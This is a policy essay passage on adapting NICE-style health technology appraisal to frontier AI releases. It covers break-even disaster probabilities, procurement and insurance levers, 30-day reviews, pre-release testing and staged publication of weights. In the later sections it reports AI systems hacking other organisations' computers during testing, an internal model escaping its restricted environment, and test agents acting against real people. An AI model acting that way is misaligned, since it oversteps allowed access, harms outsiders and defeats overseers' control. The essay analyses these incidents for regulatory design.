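NICE sets extra cost against extra QALYs in an ICER, but the committee appraising Model X has to set QALYs gained against QALYs at risk. Suppose the model would bring a benefit of 100,000 QALYs, for example by giving a million people an extra tenth of a QALY each through earlier diagnosis. Suppose also that releasing it might cause a pandemic that costs 300 million QALYs, equivalent to ten million deaths with 30 QALYs lost in each. Release does more good than harm on average only if:

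Probability of disaster × 300 million < 100,000

The break-even probability is therefore 1 in 3,000. Two experts could both think a disaster is very unlikely and still reach opposite verdicts. If one puts the chance at 1 in 30,000, the expected loss is 10,000 QALYs and the net gain is 90,000. If the other puts it at 1 in 300, the expected loss is a million QALYs and the net loss is 900,000.

The body cannot tell from any test record which expert is right. The 3/n rule applies to releases as well as requests, so the body would need about 9,000 comparable releases without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 3,000 per release. Developers have released far fewer frontier models than that, and the older ones are poor evidence about the newest. More tests on Model X would show more about its abilities, but the chance of a disaster also depends on who wants to cause one,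 what other resources they have and how well others defend against it.

Harms to patients are mostly countable and separate, in that one patient's bad reaction does not cause another's. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, about ten of the first 10,000 patients will be affected. Doctors will report some of those cases, and the regulator can restrict the drug before millions of people take it. But in a pandemic or a large cyberattack, the losses occur together, possibly before anyone has noticed a warning sign.

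The committee could avoid this calculation by setting a limit on dangerous abilities that no benefit could justify exceeding. Many developers already set such limits. A limit is easier to apply, but whoever chooses it still has to judge how much danger is acceptable.

A better reply is to ask a question the two experts can agree on. Suppose an extra safeguard would halve the chance of disaster but lose 1,000 QALYs of benefit by sometimes blocking harmless requests. The safeguard is worth having if the original chance of disaster is above 1 in 150,000. Both experts put the chance higher than that, so they can agree to require the safeguard even though they disagree about releasing the model. An appraisal body could do a lot of useful work this way without establishing the probability of a disaster.

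### A verdict without a payer

Suppose the committee advises against releasing Model X. If Model X were a medicine, the NHS could refuse to pay for it, and the company would lose most of its English market. But Model X has millions of buyers, and most of them will never read the committee's report.

Government purchasing rules are the most obvious substitute. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls federal purchasing "the fastest lever available" in the United States. Taylor, who established the American testing centre and now runs an AI company, wants federal agencies to buy systems that come with evidence of what testers checked, how they checked it and how uncertain the results are. His precedent is FIPS 140, a federal standard for encryption products. The US standards institute has run a programme to validate products against the standard since 1995, and Taylor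 credits the programme with creating a market for trustworthy products.

An agency that buys encryption wants it to be secure for its own protection, so its interests largely match the public's. When an agency buys Model X, it has good reason to care whether the model is reliable, but much less reason to care whether criminals elsewhere can misuse it. Some agencies may even want the model because it is good at hacking.

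Government buyers may also be too small a part of the market to make the developer delay a release. If Model X earned $24 billion a year and governments accounted for 5% of that, their refusal to buy it would cost the developer $1.2 billion a year, while a one-month delay to fix the problem would cost $2 billion. The developer would do better to release the model and lose the government contracts. If banks, hospitals and other large buyers followed the same verdict and half the revenue were at stake, the developer would have a strong reason to wait. Procurement could therefore work reasonably well for reliability, which all these buyers want.

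Insurance looks more promising for harm to outsiders, because an insurer that has to pay the victims has a reason to read the committee's report. It would work only if the law made developers liable for the harm and required them to carry insurance. Even then, the premium might be too small to change anyone's behaviour. If an insurer covered the first $5 billion of damage and thought the chance of a disaster was 1 in 3,000, it would expect to pay out about $1.7 million. It might charge several times as much to be safe, and the developer would barely notice. If the disaster did $200 billion of damage, the other $195 billion would fall on the victims or the taxpayer. The insurer also has no better way than the committee to estimate the probability.

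Neither substitute can give a verdict on Model X the force that the NHS gives a verdict on a medicine. Parliament could instead let a separate regulator block a release after a sufficiently bad report, as Britain already separates the licensing of medicines from their appraisal. Or it could make a developer that ignored an adverse verdict fully liable for any harm the committee had warned about. Liability would leave the decision to the developer but make a harmful release expensive, although the company could pay damages only up to the value of its assets.

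### Thirty days for a review

The main time limits in a NICE appraisal can add up to 28 weeks, whereas Hassabis's plan and the American executive order both allow up to 30 days. Even 30 days could be too long for a developer that releases models quickly. If a company kept releasing four models every seven weeks, it would release 16 during one 28-week appraisal. With 30-day reviews, the appraisal body would usually be reviewing two or three of that company's models at once, along with other developers' models.

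Thirty days is enough time for assessors to run automated tests and have experts attack the safeguards, but not to run a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which the laboratory work alone took eight weeks.

The body would have to do most of its work before Model X was finished. NICE now starts work on some medicines eight months before the expected licence, and the appraisal body could choose the hazards, comparators and pass marks long before it received a model. It could also test unfinished versions during training. Taylor compares this with chip factories, which can measure a silicon wafer after each step to find out what went wrong while there is still time to act. The body would then use the last 30 days to check whether the finished model matched the earlier results. Trials with people could continue after release and inform the second appraisal.

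Not every release needs a full review. A smaller, cheaper version of a model the body has already appraised could get a short one. To avoid the "predicate creep" seen in medical device reviews, the body should compare the new version with the last model that went through the full process. Because releases are so frequent, the best approach may be to certify the developer's processes, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, and test each new model only for the most severe hazards.

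### Harm before release

An appraisal just before release would come too late to prevent some harms. Taylor recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed or faced reports that their AI systems had hacked into other organisations' computers during testing. Some of the models were not yet on sale to the public, and an HTA body would not yet have given its verdict on them.

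American law barely regulated this stage. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (July 2026) that OpenAI was not legally required to disclose its incident. California and New York require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. No law governed the security of models that companies used internally. OpenAI had also shut down another internal model after the model got out of its restricted environment.

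A company that wants to try a new drug on volunteers normally needs permission from the licensing regulator and an ethics committee, which examine the earlier evidence, the doses and the rules for stopping the trial. The HTA body becomes involved later, so an AI appraisal body modelled only on NICE would not cover this earlier stage. The biology trial needed an ethics board's approval before any of its 153 participants started work, but a company could test a model's hacking ability without outside permission.

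Several people have proposed an equivalent for AI. Belfield (2024) suggested in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers should first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval in advance, as they would for a rocket launch or a high-risk biology experiment. OpenAI moved in the same direction in September 2026, when it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI admitted that it would be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

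Its later *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers show at each new level of capability that their safeguards are adequate before going further. It did not specify the first level or what would count as passing. Drug researchers can start with a tiny dose and a few volunteers who have agreed to the risk, but an escaped AI agent could attack the computers of people who never consented. An authority would therefore need to set strict conditions for containment from the start.

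Simulation could make some of the testing safer. Williams and colleagues had one model imitate the responses of files, programs and networks, so that an unreleased model could work on realistic tasks without touching live systems. In the most realistic version, another model was shown pairs of real and simulated records and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They tested this on OpenAI's own coding work, and the result may not hold if a model makes a determined attempt to break out.

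Whoever authorises such tests should also authorise the government's own tests. AISI had to pause its riskiest tests after its agents acted against real people, and a standing body that tested Model X for the same abilities would create the same danger.

### Switching off Model X

Suppose the developer releases Model X on its own servers, and six months later the appraisal body finds that criminals are using it to attack hospitals. The developer can withdraw the model within hours, or restrict it for everyone at once, whereas a recalled drug may remain in pharmacies and homes for weeks. The second appraisal therefore suits hosted models well, provided the body has decided in advance when it will review the model, who is responsible for the data and what consequence will follow. Businesses that have built products on Model X will object to losing it, as patients object to losing a drug, so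 the developer should keep an older model ready to replace it.

The possibility of withdrawal also changes the earlier calculation. If monitoring let the developer switch off the model in time to prevent half of all possible disasters, the expected loss would halve. The break-even probability would rise from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,500, and the committee could reasonably accept somewhat weaker evidence.

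None of this applies once the developer publishes the weights, because users can then run the model without monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals. The committee would therefore have to judge Model X with its safeguards off and use the stricter break-even figure. The appraisal should also count the benefits of published weights, which let independent researchers study the model and let hospitals use it without sending patients' data to another company.

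The best reply is to release in stages. The developer could host Model X for six months, collect evidence of misuse, and return for a second appraisal before publishing the weights. By then other developers might have published something equally capable, which would reduce both the benefit and the added danger of publishing them. The delay would also give software companies time to use the hosted version to find and fix flaws in their products. But six months without evidence of misuse would not prove the weights safe, since the people most likely to misuse them may be waiting for a copy that nobody can monitor.

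If the committee wrongly approved publication, it could not reverse the decision, and the mistake would also affect later appraisals. Model X would become the best model that anyone can download, so its score of 60% on the hacking tasks would replace the old comparator's 45%. A new model that scored 62% would then appear to add little danger, because its score would be only two points higher.
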